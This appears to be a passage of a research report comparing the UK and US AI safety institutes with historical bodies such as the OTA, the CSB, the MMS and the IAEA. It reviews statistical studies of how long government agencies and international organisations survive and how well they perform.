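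Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took over some of the OTA's work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 they opened a dedicated office, which they planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Even so, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), proposes another office to advise Congress on science and technology.

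### The UN Atomic Energy Commission

Governments created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima. In *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), the UN General Assembly asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons, keep atomic energy peaceful and guard against cheating. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, offered to give up his country's bombs once international controls were in place. He insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violation.

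The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It abstained when the commission voted on 31 December. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

The commission kept meeting anyway, and had held more than 200 meetings in nearly two years by the time it reported an impasse in May 1948, according to the IAEA. Shils records in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union had twice rejected the majority's reports and that the majority now saw no useful purpose in continuing. The Soviet Union then vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council, as Physics Today reported in 1950. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

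Better management could hardly have saved it. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations.

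In this case the first year did predict the outcome. The commission could achieve nothing unless two rival powers agreed, so their deadlock was a much worse sign than the loss of a director would have been. But its failure did not rule out all cooperation on the problem. Eleven years after the commission's creation, the same two countries helped found the IAEA, which required much less of them.

The UK institute and the US center can operate without an agreement between rival powers. The international agreement on AI that Burnham proposed in November 2026 would require rival powers to agree, and the 1946 commission is a closer precedent for that proposal than for either institute.

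### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants and recommends ways to prevent them. According to GAO (2008), Congress modelled it on the NTSB's aviation investigators, and like them it has no enforcement authority. Congress created the CSB in 1990, but GAO's *Chemical Safety Board* (1999) gives fiscal year 1998 as its first year of operation, with a budget of $4 million.

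The board then put much of its effort into an internal dispute. For most of the first two years its chairman, Paul Hill, made the important management decisions alone, GAO (2000) told Congress. By January 2000 the board had finished only three investigation reports, according to EHS Today's *CSB in Danger of Bankruptcy, Member Warns* (2000). Hill resigned as chairman that month but kept his seat, and the dispute continued. That summer GAO's *Chemical Safety Board* (2000) found limited progress on the backlog, and the board had started no new investigation since March 1999. Hill's three colleagues asked President Clinton to remove him. He left in October, according to EHS Today's *Paul Hill Resigns from Chemical Safety Board* (2000).

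The CSB later became much more productive. It has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Regulators mostly ask whether a company broke a rule, but the CSB can also look for causes that no rule covers. After a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the CSB blamed postponed maintenance and poor communication.

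A count of recommendations measures the board's activity, and nobody knows how many accidents its advice has prevented. Industry support is somewhat better evidence of the board's value, though companies may also prefer an investigator that cannot fine them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that the American Chemistry Council, the companies' trade association, was lobbying to keep the board and called its reports a valuable resource.

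The main threat to the CSB in 2026 comes from the White House. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reports that President Trump has tried six times to end the board's funding. His administration says the board duplicates the work of other agencies and that its independence from the president makes it unconstitutional. The president has also left three of its five seats empty.

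The president cannot disband the Chemical Safety Board himself, because a statute established it (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB and the 119th Congress*, 2025). He has therefore asked Congress to stop funding it, which is how the OTA ended. Congress has so far refused, and in January 2026 it voted $14 million for the board (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 23 January (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

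That money covered the board only until the end of September. On 26 May a tank of caustic chemicals ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Within a week a CSB team was at the site, and the local member of Congress was using the disaster to argue for the board's funding. The 2027 budget was still undecided on 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that normally funds the board.

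The current threat to the CSB has little to do with its first years. Hill left 26 years ago, and the White House objects to the board's independence, not its old management. The CSB's first three years were also much less productive than the UK institute's, so poor early output does not rule out useful work later.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had far more power than the CSB, because it enforced safety rules on offshore oil rigs. It also managed the development of offshore energy and collected the government's share of the revenue. The Center for Effective Government's *Obama Administration Starts Reforms at MMS* notes that the agency was taking money from the companies whose safety it oversaw. Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS by order in January 1982 and gave it work from three other agencies, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's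 *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*.

By 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general and GAO had both raised concerns about the MMS, and the administration and Congress had begun to act on them (Hogue's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*). In 2009 the department introduced new ethics standards and ended a programme under which companies paid royalties in oil and gas instead of cash (Department of the Interior's *The Reorganization of the Former Minerals Management Service*).

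On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Twenty-nine days later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split into separate bodies for energy development, safety and revenue. He said the MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Department of the Interior, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). He didn't need a vote in Congress because Watt had created the service by order. The UK institute and the US center have no statute either, so a minister could break them up just as quickly.

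The MMS is weak evidence about early turbulence, because the best-known warnings about it date from its third decade. It is better evidence about founding conditions, because the conflict that Salazar gave as his reason for dissolving it had been part of its design from the start. That does not prove the conflict caused the explosion, since a regulator concerned only with safety might have missed the same faults on the rig. After the break-up, the MMS's work passed to the new bodies.

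### Which bodies do the institutes resemble?

None of the historical bodies matches the institutes on every feature that might affect how they turn out.

| Body | Legal basis | Power to compel | Access to private information | Pace of the technology | Visible accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and US center | Government decision, no statute | None | Voluntary, from AI companies | New models within months | None yet on the scale of a meltdown or an airliner crash |
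| IAEA | Treaty | Can report a state but not force entry | By agreement with each state | Slow | Rare, and states hide violations |
| NRC | Statute | Can refuse licences and shut plants | Legal right to inspect | Slow | Rare but obvious |
| FAA | Statute | Can ground aircraft | Legal right, but relies heavily on manufacturers | Moderate | Common at first, now rare |
| IPCC | Decision of two UN bodies | None | Needs little, as it assesses published research | Not a technology; climate changes over decades | Gradual harm |
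| OTA | Statute | Subpoena by vote of its board | Legal right to government data | Varied by topic | Not part of its work |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | UN resolution | None | None | Fast | Two bombed cities |
| CSB | Statute | Cannot enforce its advice | Can enter sites and demand records after an accident | Slow | Frequent |
| MMS | Departmental order, enforcing existing laws | Could enforce safety rules | Legal right to inspect | Moderate | Rare but obvious |

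The institutes are closest to the OTA and the CSB in function, because all of them mainly inform people who have the power to act. The institutes' early troubles look survivable when compared with those of the OTA, the CSB and the IPCC, since all three did good work after difficult beginnings. In legal basis, the institutes are closer to the MMS, which lasted less than a month after it lost political support. The choice of comparison therefore changes the forecast, and also whether it concerns the quality of the institutes' work or their survival. The OTA's history is reassuring about quality but alarming about survival.

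IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank study, reports that some analysts criticise the institutes for duplicating existing bodies and for their close relations with industry. The OTA was abolished on the grounds of duplication, and the White House makes the same argument against the CSB. An institute's best answer is to do something that no other public body does. The UK institute does this by testing unreleased models, though it can continue only as long as companies supply them. Another agency could more easily take over the general guidance that Japan's institute publishes.

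The institutes' access is most like the IAEA's, because the party being examined has a lot of influence over what the examiners see. But states that accept IAEA inspections take on legal duties and can face consequences for breaking them, while an AI company with a voluntary agreement can simply stop giving access.

The pace of AI is the hardest feature to match in a historical comparison. After Three Mile Island, the NRC spent many years improving reactors that stayed in service for decades. The IAEA had 13 years to train inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. If an AI institute took 18 months to produce a report, as the OTA often did, the developer would probably have replaced the model it covered before the report came out. An institute that took 20 years to go from a bad start to a good record, as the NRC did, could therefore improve too late to make a difference.

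Visible accidents also affect whether a body keeps its funding. Each explosion at a chemical plant reminds Congress what the CSB is for, whereas the OTA had no disasters to investigate and few defenders when Congress defunded it. AI institutes that test models before release have a related problem, because the public sees no accident when they find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it.

### Historical analogies in the AI debate

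The best-known comparison is with the IAEA. According to Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, OpenAI's head Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that its creation was a precedent for regulating AI. The comparison is more persuasive for today's agency than for the one that opened in 1957 without any safeguards system. It also has limited bearing on a national laboratory, because the IAEA is an international inspectorate.

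Röhrlich warns that simple analogies underestimate how complicated global governance is. In her account, for example, most nuclear crises were arguments about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses, and negotiation and experience helped to draw it. The lack of a clear line for AI today is therefore not a decisive difference, although people often say that nuclear technology has such a line and AI does not.

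She also rejects the story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The failure of the UN Atomic Energy Commission supports her view, because it came after the bombings had shown what the weapons could do. This is discouraging for anyone who expects an AI disaster to produce effective international control. The NRC and aviation histories are more hopeful, but in those cases a single government could act without a rival's agreement.

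Röhrlich points out that building institutions is also a way to claim leadership. Eisenhower's plan for the IAEA helped to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and drew attention away from its military side. A proposal for an AI agency could serve a country or a company in the same way. That is a reason to examine the details, but it does not make the proposal wrong, since the IAEA did useful work whatever Eisenhower's motives were.

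A review by the Legal Priorities Project sorts proposals for international AI institutions into seven models, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits. It covers 47 proposed institutions, more than 33 common historical examples and 22 less familiar ones. The IAEA appears under four of the seven models, so "an IAEA for AI" could mean a body that coordinates policy, enforces limits, responds to emergencies or distributes benefits.

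Nearly all of the review's historical examples are institutions or projects that governments built. One exception is the Atomic Development Authority, which would have run dangerous nuclear facilities under the American proposals of 1946. This selection makes sense for a catalogue of possible designs, because a working institution offers more detail to copy, but it would be a poor sample for estimating how often such designs succeed.

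### When an imperfect comparison is better than none

A reference class is useful if it produces a smaller error than the alternatives, even when the match is imperfect. A small class of close matches also produces a large error. Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints, which is a weaker claim than the sceptic's rejection of all such comparisons.

Suppose a forecaster uses the success rate in some class of past bodies to estimate an institute's chance of success. If the class is a random sample, the typical error (the root mean square error) is

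typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of bodies in the class and p is the true success rate for bodies of that kind. The bias is the gap between that rate and the rate for bodies just like the institutes. With a success rate of 50 percent, the typical error is about 18 percentage points for eight perfectly matched bodies, and about 11 points for 80 bodies with a bias of 10 points. The larger class has the smaller typical error until its bias exceeds about 17 points.

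The sceptic can reply that nobody knows how large the bias is, and that it could be 40 points for a technology as unusual as AI. This is a fair objection to quoting a precise figure, but the inside view also has an unknown error, and there are no past cases to check it against. The forecaster can also try several reference classes. The choice between them matters little if they give similar answers, and the more the answers differ, the more uncertain the forecast should be.

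The formula cannot produce a usable base rate from the eight bodies in these histories, because they are not a random sample. Four were included because they are famous and four because they ended, failed or nearly closed. The share that succeeded depends on that choice, and a different choice could have made it almost anything. A usable rate has to come from a list compiled without regard to how the bodies turned out.

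## Statistical studies of survival, mandate change and performance

Political scientists have compiled several such lists, mostly from government manuals and treaty records, and used them to study how long public bodies last. Few have measured how well the bodies work, because a closing date is much easier to find than a record of performance.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that a body closes in a given year, provided it has survived until then. To estimate it, researchers divide the number of bodies that closed at a certain age by the number that were still open when they reached that age. The share that lasts t years is then

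share surviving = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ),

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year of a body's life, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on.

Suppose a study follows 100 agencies with different founding dates.

| Year of life | Open at the start | Closed during the year | Hazard | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 80 | 16 | 20% | 72% |
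| Third | 40 | 4 | 10% | 65% |

Of the 100 agencies, 30 closed during the study. Another 10 were only a year old when it ended, and 24 were only two years old, so researchers could not observe whether they survived for three years. Statisticians call such cases censored. Counting them as survivors would give a three-year survival rate of 70 percent, and leaving them out would give 55 percent. Survival analysis includes each agency for as long as researchers could observe it, which gives a rate of 65 percent.

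Most of the studies compare different kinds of agency using a method named after the statistician David Cox, which estimates how much a feature, such as a small budget, multiplies the hazard. This multiplier is called the hazard ratio. If the hazard is 3 percent a year, about 26 percent of agencies close within ten years. A feature with a hazard ratio of 2 raises the hazard to 6 percent a year, and about 46 percent of agencies with that feature close within ten years.

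### Theories of how risk changes with age

Arthur Stinchcombe, the sociologist behind the idea of imprinting, also argued that new organisations are especially likely to fail, which he called the liability of newness. Their staff have to learn unfamiliar roles and work with strangers, and the organisations have no settled relations with the people they depend on. The risk of failure should therefore be highest at the start and fall from then on. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, who wrote on American government, expected public agencies to follow the same pattern, becoming more secure as they won support among the groups they served.

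Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predict instead that risk peaks some years after the founding. In their model, politicians don't know how good a new agency is, and they learn mainly from rare and costly events such as scandals and disasters. They keep a running total:

excess losses = losses so far − (average agency's loss rate × this agency's age).

They close the agency when this total passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because a closure is almost impossible to reverse and waiting brings more information. The hazard of closure starts at zero, rises as bad agencies become apparent, and falls once most of the remaining agencies are good. For some agencies, the total never reaches the threshold.

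Some theories of agency design imply that the risk to an agency only rises over time, because the politicians who create it protect it while they hold power. It should therefore be safest at the beginning and more exposed as they leave office.

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) is more about how regulators behave than whether they survive. It describes a four-stage life cycle. First, reformers campaign for a commission, often for decades. The young commission is aggressive but inexperienced, and faces well-organised opponents. In maturity, the public loses interest and the commission comes to depend on the industry's goodwill. In old age, it mostly protects that industry until a scandal or an emergency forces change.

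### Do government agencies die?

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of the 1923 agencies had disappeared. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives this as 15 percent.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, existed in neither of the two years Kaufman compared, so he did not count its closure. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure.

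Lewis used the United States Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of terminated agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis's article gives this as 62 percent, but the correct figure is 59 percent, which is the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

An agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when it was founded. The hazard was roughly twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by law faced about half the hazard of those that the executive created on its own authority.

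Lewis defined death broadly in this study. An agency counted as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even when many of its staff and some of its work carried on. A large enough mandate shift could therefore count as a death. Lewis also excluded advisory commissions and research institutions, so the 59 percent figure is weak evidence about such bodies.

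### When the risk peaks

Carpenter and Lewis tested their theory on 398 of these agencies, after removing the temporary ones and making some corrections. Of these, 227 had ended, and the median agency lasted 12 years. A simple graph of the hazard rises to a peak at about five years and then falls unevenly, with a second bump at 28 years, when few agencies were left to observe. Statistical models that adjust for politics and the economy put the peak between five and 12 years, and the article's conclusion gives 12 as the best estimate.

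Both the date of the peak and the initial rise are uncertain. In the model that makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the curve, the risk in the fifth year is about twice that in the first. But the difference has a p-value of about 0.10, so chance could have produced it. One of the other models can only produce a curve that falls steadily or rises and then falls, so it could not have revealed a more complicated pattern.

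These results count against the strict version of the liability of newness, in which an agency's first year is the most dangerous. They fit reasonably well with a looser version, in which the first decade or so is riskier than later years, but not with the idea that risk rises throughout an agency's life.

The study also found that the hazard of closure was lower when the federal deficit was larger, which contradicts the common belief that governments close agencies to save money in hard times. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the short-term costs of closing an agency, such as severance pay and setting up a replacement.

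### Founding design

If founding conditions leave a lasting imprint, an agency's original structure should affect its survival for decades. Boin and colleagues tested this on the 63 federal organisations that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up between 1933 and 1936 as part of the New Deal. They all began during the same economic crisis, under the same president and with his party in control of Congress, which removes many of the differences that make agencies hard to compare. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and 54 percent had lasted no more than 12 years.

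The effects of design changed direction as the organisations aged. For those with a board or commission at the top instead of a single administrator, the estimates give

hazard ratio = e^(3.447 − 1.851 ln t),

where t is the organisation's age in years. At age two this is almost 9, so a board went with a much higher risk. It falls to 1 at about six and a half years, and by age 20 it is roughly 0.12, which means about an eighth of the risk. Independence from existing departments followed a similar path and became an advantage after about five and a half years. Placement outside the executive office and the cabinet had the opposite effect, protecting organisations for about 14 years and endangering them later.

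This result supports a weaker form of imprinting than the usual one. Founding features mattered for a long time, but an observer who saw their effect in the first five years would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the next twenty. It may be peculiar to the New Deal. All 63 organisations reached the same age at about the same time, so a change at age six is hard to tell apart from a change around 1940, when the country was preparing for war. The study controls for war years, but that cannot remove the effects of everything else happening in Washington.

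The evidence that a legal basis helps agencies survive is more consistent. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, studied 142 independent federal agencies (those outside the cabinet departments) between 1933 and 2011. They ranked each agency's origin on a four-step scale from an act of Congress down to a departmental order. Each step down multiplied the hazard of termination by about 1.56, so an agency at the bottom of the scale had nearly four times the risk of one at the top. Agencies in the smallest quarter by budget had about three times the risk of larger ones.

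The average yearly hazard (the number of terminations divided by the total years researchers observed the agencies) differs a good deal between these samples.

| Study | US bodies covered | Ended | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 created in 1946–97 | 251 by 1997 | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 created in 1946–97 | 227 by 1997 | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal bodies | 63 created in 1933–36 | 47 by 2007 | 2.5% |
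| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142 that existed at some point in 1933–2011 | 74 by 2011 | 1.5% |

The independent agencies probably have the lowest rate because many are old and Congress created most of them by law. The definitions of death also vary. An average rate can hide large differences between groups of agencies. A constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year would have closed about a quarter of the New Deal bodies within 12 years, but more than half closed in that time.

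### Whether a change of mission affects survival

The study of independent agencies is the most direct test of how a change of mandate affects a public body's chances of survival. Most writers on public administration assume that agencies have to adapt to survive. Organisational ecologists, who study whole populations of organisations, think adaptation is more likely to do harm. They argue that change uses up resources and provokes resistance, that leaders seldom know enough to choose the right change, and that circumstances have changed again by the time they carry it out. They also argue that the people an organisation depends on value reliability, which a change of purpose puts in doubt.

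Boin and colleagues used the same government manual as Lewis, in which each agency describes its own purposes every year. They compared each entry with the previous year's and counted every purpose that had been added or dropped. Forty-two agencies never changed their stated mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. They also recorded when legislation affected each agency, so they could separate mission changes that came before a new law from those that came after it.

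The table shows the resulting hazard ratios. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals worked out from the published standard errors.

| Mission change | Hazard ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Each purpose added | 0.43 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Each purpose removed | 1.19 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| One year before legislation | 7.43 | 3 to 17 |
| Two years before legislation | 4.06 | 1.6 to 10 |
| Same year as legislation | 3.58 or 8.75, depending on the model | 1 to 13, or 3 to 29 |
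| One year after legislation | 0.23 | 0.04 to 1.5 |
| Two years after legislation | 0.12 | 0.01 to 1 |

Adding or removing purposes had no statistically significant effect on survival. Neither did leaving the mission unchanged, so the study did not support the ecologists' advice to do so. But it also did not show that mission changes are harmless, because the data are compatible with each added purpose cutting the hazard by 90 percent or nearly doubling it.

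Timing did seem to matter. With an average hazard of 1.5 percent a year, ratios of 7.43, 4.06 and 0.12 mean yearly risks of about 11, 6 and 0.2 percent. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for Congress to act and then adjust its mission. They suggest that a voluntary change attracts political attention and makes people suspect something is wrong.

I find the warning about early changes more convincing than the advice to wait, though both rest on very few cases. The article's summary statistics imply that only about five of the 74 terminations coincided with a mission change one year before legislation. For changes two years after legislation, the number is about one, roughly what we would expect if such changes made no difference. The protective effect appears only after the model adjusts for the other variables.

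Cause and effect are also hard to separate. An agency that is losing support in Congress may rewrite its mission to try to save itself, and the same loss of support may lead to a new law and then to closure. Some of the laws may have been early steps towards closing the agency. In either case the change of mission would be a symptom of trouble. No one could use the result to make a forecast at the time, because a mission change counts as early only if legislation follows within a year or two.

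The measure has limits, some of which the article acknowledges. An agency can rewrite its stated purposes without changing what its staff do, or change their work without telling the manual's editors. The sample excludes bureaus inside cabinet departments, partly because the manual contains too little information about them. In one of the study's checks, an unfriendly president cut the hazard by more than half, the opposite of Lewis's finding. The article does not explain the difference, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single estimate from this literature.

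### How international organisations end

International organisations cease to exist less often than American agencies do, but such endings are not rare. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* traces 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. An older, widely used dataset had recorded 178 terminations among 528 organisations.

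Deaths of organisations clustered around upheavals, including the two world wars and decolonisation. Organisations with worldwide membership lasted longer than regional ones, and those with several broad functions outlasted those with one narrow task, probably because a shock in one region or field was less likely to destroy their whole purpose. A broad mandate may therefore help an organisation survive, though changing the mandate midway is a separate question.

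Technical and scientific organisations were less likely than others to cease to exist, and security organisations were more likely to. Security organisations tended to end in times of upheaval, and governments tended not to replace them. Technical ones often closed in peacetime and were replaced by bodies that did similar work, as the interwar air navigation commission was. The dataset leaves out bodies, such as the IPCC, that other international organisations created. Earlier research had found that such offshoots ended at a higher rate between 1981 and 1992.

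*What Kills International Organizations?*, which combines statistics up to 2016 with historical case studies, likewise finds that external shocks are a leading reason organisations cease to exist. If so, an organisation's early conduct can only partly predict whether it will survive.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 to find features that help an organisation withstand such pressure. Only the size of the secretariat was significant, with large-staffed organisations surviving longer. A large staff may be better able to adapt and to defend the organisation, but governments also give more staff to organisations they value and would have kept anyway. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that 21 major organisations have dissolved since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor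 ones.

A member's departure is a less reliable sign of trouble than it seems. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, finds that a single exit can have no effect on how long an organisation lasts, while several exits raise the risk that it will die. When a region's dominant power leaves, the shock can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation.

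### Why survival is a poor substitute for effectiveness

There is little sign that governments mostly close the worst public bodies. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that performed badly against their targets were no more likely to be closed than the rest. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention, and the replacements performed no better. If good and bad agencies close at the same rate, an agency's survival is not evidence of its quality.

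Some bodies also close because they have done their job. The New Deal's relief organisations, which existed to deal with mass poverty and unemployment, lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the other New Deal bodies. A survival study records these closures the same way it records the abolition of a failing agency.

Other bodies stay open but do almost nothing. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, went dormant four months after it was founded in 1988, according to Gray. It held some meetings until 1994 and then did not convene in full until 2012, yet standard datasets record it as continuously alive. Gray separates zombies from living organisations because of such cases, whereas a survival analysis would count both as surviving.

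More troubling, Bernstein's life cycle suggests that the same process could protect a regulator from termination and make it worse at regulating. Downs and Lowi thought agencies became durable by building close ties with the groups they served. For a regulator, one of those groups is the industry, and Bernstein thought that closeness to industry ruined regulators as they aged. A captured commission would then have powerful supporters and a low hazard of termination. Survival data cannot test this because they contain no measure of how strictly an agency regulates.

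The histories of individual regulators only partly fit Bernstein's life cycle. Boeing's influence over the FAA looks like the maturity stage, but the FAA relied on industry for some of its checks from the beginning, and flying became much safer over the same decades. The NRC was weakest in its first years, when Bernstein would have expected it to be aggressive, though it may have inherited an old agency's habits from the AEC.

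Gray has since proposed a more informative measure in a policy brief for the United Nations University. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with their past levels and sorts organisations into life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. This would identify a declining body before it closes, but it still measures activity rather than effectiveness.

### Studies that measure performance

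In a 2017 article, the political scientist Ranjit Lall measured the performance of international organisations more directly, using grades that donor governments had begun to give the organisations they funded. Organisations whose staff had more policy autonomy in practice, meaning they could set priorities and propose programmes without interference from member states, received better grades. Formal autonomy was a poor guide to autonomy in practice. Lall argues that governments often try to make an organisation serve their own interests whatever its charter says, and that it can resist better if it has allies outside government or does technically complex work.

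This evidence bears more directly on long-run effectiveness than the survival studies do, and it gives some support to the view that losing independence is worse than losing a name or a director. Its main weakness is that it compares organisations over a short period. Governments may leave an organisation alone because it performs well, which would produce the same association. Donors may also give better grades to organisations that share their priorities, and they can only grade organisations that still exist.

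There is less evidence on how changing an organisation affects its performance, and the findings are mixed. Boin and colleagues cite one study in which adaptability contributed modestly to the effectiveness of American agencies, and another in which adaptation worsened the performance of Texas school districts. School districts are very different from technical safety bodies, but researchers study schools more than nuclear inspectors, partly because they can measure schools' results every year.

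A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that relates public bodies' losses of leaders, money or independence in their first decade to their performance decades later.

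## Whether early trouble predicted later performance

Without such a study, the best available check is to code the eight bodies from the earlier histories by hand. This can show which claims about early trouble are false and how much the answer depends on a few judgement calls.

### Eight bodies on the same variables

A question mark in the table means that a reasonable person could code the entry differently. The aviation row covers the American regulators from the Aeronautics Branch of 1926 to the FAA.

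| Body | Early shock | Mandate shift | Legal basis | Expert staff | Control over publication | Access to information | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Lost access to Western Europe | Wider from 1970 | Treaty | Kept and expanded | Partial: some reports go only to governments (?) | Needs each state's consent | Good on declared material, poor on hidden programmes (?) |
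| NRC | Fire, then a meltdown; lost public trust | Wider from 1979 (?) | Statute | Kept from the AEC | Yes | Legal right | Good, with serious lapses (?) |
| Aviation regulators | Industry protests, budget cuts | Wider in 1934 and 1938 | Statute | Mostly kept through reorganisations | Gave it up by 1929 (?), regained it from 1934 | Voluntary until 1934 | Very good for airlines, with serious lapses |
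| IPCC | Disputes over its second report | Narrower from 1990 | Decision of two UN bodies | Volunteers, who vary by report (?) | Shared with governments | Published research | Accurate; effect on emissions unclear |
| OTA | Lost two directors and part of its requested budget | None | Statute | Cuts in 1977 (?) | Yes (?) | Legal right to government data | Respected, then closed |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | Superpower deadlock (?) | None | UN resolution | Little of its own (?) | Yes | None | Failed |
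| CSB | Feud on its board, chairman resigned | None | Statute | Unclear (?) | Yes | Legal right after accidents | Productive; effect on safety unknown (?) |
| MMS | None found (?) | None | Departmental order | Came from older agencies | Unclear (?) | Legal right | Poor (?) |

Some of the question marks are important, including the one over the NRC's later performance. That performance looks good if we judge it by how the plants it regulated ran. But GAO had doubted for many years whether the agency was carrying out its safety mission effectively (GAO 1999). It found that the NRC had not defined what makes a plant safe, had not pushed utilities hard enough to obey the rules, and had let them take too long to fix problems. The plants could have improved despite these failings, because INPO and the owners were also working on safety.

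The aviation entry on publication depends on what counts as losing control. The Aeronautics Branch kept the power to publish but stopped using it after the industry protested. The UN commission's deadlock is not strictly a loss, since the commission never had the agreement it needed. The MMS's early years may look calm only because few people have written about them.

On a generous reading, six of the eight bodies did their central task well for a long time, and all six had early trouble. The UN commission and the MMS did badly, and neither clearly had early trouble. Taken literally, this makes early trouble a good sign. If early trouble were unrelated to performance, the chance that the two bodies without clear early trouble would also be the two that did badly would be 1 in 28, or about 4 percent, which would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

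The result does not hold if the entries with question marks are classified differently. Counting the UN commission's deadlock as early trouble raises the chance to 1 in 4. If a historian then found early trouble at the MMS, all eight bodies would have had it, leaving none without it for comparison. The calculation also wrongly treats the eight as a random sample.

No other column separates the good bodies from the bad ones either. The two poor performers were based on a UN resolution and a departmental order, but the IPCC, which performed well, also has no statute or treaty. The MMS performed poorly even though it had experienced staff and a legal right to inspect rigs.

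### The year-three test

Another way to judge early signs is to ask what an observer would have forecast when each body was about three years old, as the AI safety institutes are now.

In 1960 the IAEA ran a modest aid programme and had safeguards on a few tons of uranium in Japan. Fischer writes that to some observers it seemed "little more than a means of meeting certain rather low priority needs" of developing countries, and that people asked whether existing UN agencies could have done the same work. It had also missed an obvious opportunity. In 1958 experts from eight countries proposed an international body to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The IAEA was the only global atomic organisation, but Western governments insisted that it confine itself to peaceful uses.

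The signs were worse a year later, in 1961, when the agency elected Sigvard Eklund as director general and the Soviet governor walked out, announcing that he would neither speak to Eklund nor answer his letters. The Soviet Union later supported Eklund for four more terms. The agency's safeguards budget more than tripled between 1965 and 1970, from $354,000 to $1.27 million.

*The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes a dispute between the Aeronautics Branch and the Senate over accident reports. The branch at first published detailed reports, but after pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, it replaced them with half-yearly statistics that gave a percentage for each type of cause. When an airliner crashed in New Mexico in September 1929, Sam Bratton, a senator from that state, demanded the details of every earlier accident. He also wanted the Senate to consider giving airline oversight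 to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already published its findings on railway accidents. The Senate rejected this, but it forced the Commerce Department to disclose the causes of two crashes.

The branch had a serious argument for secrecy, because witnesses spoke more freely in confidence. In one case, investigators learned that a dead pilot had been drinking, but only because a friend told them privately. But the Commerce Secretary admitted that his department had shared findings with aircraft companies while withholding them from victims' families. After a crash near Kansas City in January 1930, a department inspector gave airline employees permission to destroy the wreckage, which they did overnight. He said he had allowed it because "we are trying to sell aviation to the public".

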